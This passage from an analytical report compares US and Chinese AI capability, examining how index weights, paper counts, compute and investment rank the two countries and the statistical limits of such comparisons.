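The ranking also depends on how the measures are scaled. Using each country's share of the world total, China leads by 17 percentage points on papers, while the United States leads by 21 on notable models and 62 on compute. China would then need a weight of about 71% on papers to come first, so the choice between the two scales moves the threshold by almost 20 points.

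Counting only the 100 most cited papers, instead of all papers, removes China's only lead. The United States then has the higher figure on all three measures and ranks above China with any set of weights. This could change if Hong Kong counts as part of China. China would then lead on papers by at most 56 to 46, if none of Hong Kong's 15 papers also has an author in mainland China. Even with that lead, papers would need about 78% of the weight for China to rank above the United States.

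The best model's score works poorly in such an index because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. In September 2026, the best Chinese model scored 157.3 and the best American one 162.5, so China would get 0.97 on a scale where the leader gets 1. If zero were set at GPT-4's score of 126.2 instead, China would get 0.86.

Weights do not always matter this much. NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, built an AI index from three components, including patents and investment, and gave them equal weight. Setting the weights with a statistical method instead barely changed the rankings, with correlations above 0.99 between the versions.

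This happens when a country that does well on one component usually does well on the others, as rich countries tend to. But a high correlation across many countries gives little information about the order of the top two. If the first and second of 50 countries swapped places and nothing else changed, the rank correlation would be 0.9999.

### When China passed the United States

By 2018, the last year that Cady and Etzioni studied in their 2019 forecast, China was publishing more AI papers than the United States. It passed the United States in the number of papers among the most-cited 10% in about 2020 but, by Stanford HAI's count, had not done so among the 100 most-cited papers for 2024.

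China came closest to overtaking the United States in models in January 2025, when the newly released DeepSeek-R1 drew roughly level with the best American model on Arena. That was about five years after China took the lead in the most-cited 10% of papers and at least seven years after it took the lead in total papers.

It is harder to say when Chinese models first came within a year of the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, which start in 2023, they seem to have been more than a year behind for only about two months in spring 2024, between GPT-4's first anniversary and the release of the first Chinese model to beat it. They may therefore already have been within a year when the data begin.

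Composite indexes give a different history. Fattorini and colleagues find that the United States and China had similar scores in 2017, that the United States overtook China in 2018, and that it had almost twice China's score by 2023. The US lead was larger in the next edition, although a change of method makes the two editions hard to compare. For part of this period, the gap between the two countries' best models on the ECI was narrowing.

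The first edition of the Global AI Index, in December 2019, also forecast that China was on course to overtake the United States in five to ten years, or between late 2024 and late 2029, according to The Star's *Report second place China to overtake the US in global AI race* (2019). In the 2025 edition, The Observer reported that China was closing the gap at an unprecedented pace but that the United States was still far ahead.

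### Did research output predict DeepSeek?

The case for papers begins before DeepSeek became famous, when measures of research already showed China as a near equal of the United States but measures of money showed it far behind. The gap in money has since grown. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to Lynch. If investment determined capability, Chinese models should be much more than a few months behind.

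A country's paper output may also contribute to its frontier capability because universities that publish a lot train many researchers, whom companies then hire. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace had never had an affiliation outside China, so the company must have drawn mainly on the domestic research system that the paper counts measure.

India and Europe also publish more AI papers than the United States, which is an objection to the research argument. If only highly cited papers matter, that would explain why India has fallen short, because its share of them is much smaller than its share of all AI papers. This explanation works less well for the United Kingdom, which has more top-cited papers than India but, by Stanford HAI's count, only one notable model.

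The British example depends on how one counts Google DeepMind. If Gemini is partly British, strong British research did lead to a frontier laboratory. But an American company pays for that laboratory's chips and staff, so the example supports spending as the explanation just as well.

The argument for using compute and spending as measures is that they correctly rank the United States first and China second. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Companies use this revenue to buy more chips and hire more staff. On this view, India lacks a frontier model because no Indian company has spent enough on one.

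These measures predict too large a gap between American and Chinese AI capability. Private investment is a particularly bad guide because it leaves out Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $912 billion across many industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Chinese developers can also spend less to follow the frontier than American developers spend to lead it, by using published methods and sometimes distilling American models.

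Training compute predicts capability poorly even within one country. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 came out a week apart in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude took about a tenth as much compute as training Grok, yet Claude scored almost three points higher on the ECI. However, these estimates exclude the compute that developers use for experiments.

Neither argument explains the most recent changes well. China's number of notable models doubled from 15 in 2023 to 30 in 2025, while the American number fell from 61 to 50. The 2023 figures may be too low because they come from an earlier copy of Epoch AI's list, to which Epoch AI keeps adding older models. China's share of AI papers was the same in 2023 and 2024, and its share of compute was falling.

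Spending seems to explain better which country leads, and research seems to explain better why China could follow so closely with much less money. Several other explanations would also fit the cases above.

### How little two countries can prove

Two countries can be ranked in only two orders, so a measure with no connection to AI has an even chance of ranking the United States and China in the same order as their models. If an analyst tried five unrelated measures, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got the order right. Compute gets the order right and paper counts get it wrong, but this alone is weak evidence that compute is the better measure.

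Comparing more countries would help a lot, because the chance of getting their order right by luck falls from one in six with three countries to one in 720 with six. But only two of the six countries in the first table have complete data, and the missing figures are for the countries whose ranks would be most informative. Many countries also tie at zero or one notable model, so there is little variation to predict.

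Tracking the two countries over time is less informative than it seems. Chinese papers, researchers, chips and model scores have all risen since 2023, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. A useful test would be whether scores began rising faster after papers did, but with only about four years of scores, there are too few changes in growth rate to compare.

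Comparing developers instead of countries would give many more cases. The 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025 range from OpenAI, with 19, to several with one each. Paper counts do badly in a rough version of this comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek together released 30 of the year's 95 notable models, but none of them is among the ten companies with the most AI papers in ETO's data.

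A proper comparison would record each developer's papers, staff and compute in one year and its best score a few years later, adjusting for each model's release date. Companies keep much of this information secret, especially about compute. Developers also learn from one another, so they are not independent cases. For example, after DeepSeek published the training method behind R1, rivals could use it to improve their own models without publishing papers or buying more chips.
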